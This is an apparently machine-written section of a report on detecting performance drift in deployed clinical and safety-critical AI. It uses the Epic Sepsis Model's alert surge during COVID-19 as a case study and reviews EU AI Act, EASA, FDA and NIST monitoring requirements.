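The best-documented case of clinicians noticing a possible model failure comes from the first weeks of COVID-19. The Epic Sepsis Model, used in many American hospitals, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems. They used a score threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows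 some of their weekly figures, with weeks counted from each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week three weeks before the first case to the week three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the cancellations alone can't explain the whole increase. Even if the missing patients had never caused an alert, the earlier 953 daily alerts would have come to only 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%.

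According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), nurses at the hospital noticed the change and reported that the number of alerts felt untenable. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues write that the hospital's AI governing committee, which one of them chaired, made the decision. None of these accounts mentions an automated drift monitor.

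A simple monitor might have raised the alarm sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. In the week beginning on day 7 it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above average. A chart of that share could have raised an alarm at the end of that week, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. A chart of the number of alerts would not have passed three standard deviations until the week beginning on day 21, because falling patient numbers hid the change. This calculation somewhat overstates how well the monitor would work at a single hospital, since it pools 24 hospitals and one hospital's figures would vary more.

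It is less clear whether the model had become inaccurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues, who share an author with them, did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients. But Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19. The pause was therefore defensible without proof of drift, although it may have removed some useful warnings.

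### Hospital monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The Toronto team's replay covered the same weeks. Subasri and colleagues found no significant shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020 when they used the 14-day window. The change was concentrated in the first wave, so the longer comparison diluted it.

Their other results show that it is hard to guess which changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues had listed more sensitive troponin tests, which detect heart damage, as a typical cause of trouble, but two of the Toronto hospitals introduced such tests without a detectable shift. At a third hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

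*Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) cites an AUROC 0.44 higher during the pandemic for a model retrained whenever the monitor detected a shift than for an unchanged model. This figure is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, but Subasri and colleagues report scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the five groups of diagnoses they describe in detail.

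Many US hospitals do not routinely monitor their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (2026), a review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it has put into use since 2019, and notes that few hospitals have published practical experience of this kind. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) also found few reports from working systems, and its own service has so far been tested only in a computer-based feasibility study.

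Part of the difficulty is deciding who is responsible for monitoring. People interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) repeatedly described models that worked well for one group of patients and then failed for others. Michigan at least had a committee with the authority to switch its model off.

### What the rules require

Rules can require the developer to monitor a system's performance over months and years, or require the system to warn the operator during a shift.

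The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals mainly with monitoring by the developer. For systems classed as high-risk, Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently over time, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. A drift monitor could use that stated accuracy as a baseline.

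Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A drift alert would be one way to meet these requirements, but the article doesn't require one. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also monitor its operation and inform the provider of risks. These duties would cover reports like those from Michigan's nurses if the system counted as high-risk.

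None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. It was due to apply to most of them from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act treats the fields in this report differently. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, so some grid assistants will have to comply from December 2027. An assistant that only suggests cheaper ways to relieve congestion might not count as a safety component, and grid companies could reasonably disagree about whether it does. The 2024 Act placed medical devices among the regulated products with the later compliance date.

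Aviation, railways and marine equipment mostly fall under their own laws. When the EU makes detailed rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 15 but not the monitoring duty in Article 72. An airspace supervisor and a grid dispatcher could therefore use very similar assistants under different monitoring rules.

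The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further on warnings in its concept paper of March 2024, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The agency asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the system's performance is assured, and whether outputs stay within their own limits. The system should then indicate any deviation to its users. This comes close to requiring data-drift alerts, although it wouldn't catch a forecast that had become outdated while its inputs stayed within the assured range and distribution. The concept paper is guidance and isn't legally binding. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, which would give such expectations more weight if the agency adopts them.

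In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on manufacturers. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified changes to a device, including retraining. This could shorten the time between a drift alert and a repaired model. In September 2025 the agency requested public comments, without creating any new duty, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) finds that the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

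The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a non-binding report on gaps in the monitoring of deployed AI systems. For the report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They focus mainly on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

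Rao and colleagues list gaps including late or missing outcomes, a lack of agreed baselines, and uncertainty about when to check a system. Some workshop participants asked who should do the monitoring, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also wanted thresholds for deviation from a baseline that would trigger a review or correction, but Rao and colleagues don't propose any figures.

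The articles of the AI Act described here and EASA's concept paper don't set a numerical drift threshold either. A single number would suit few of the systems they cover, but regulators could require each organisation to record the threshold it chooses, and the false-alarm rate and detection delay it expects.
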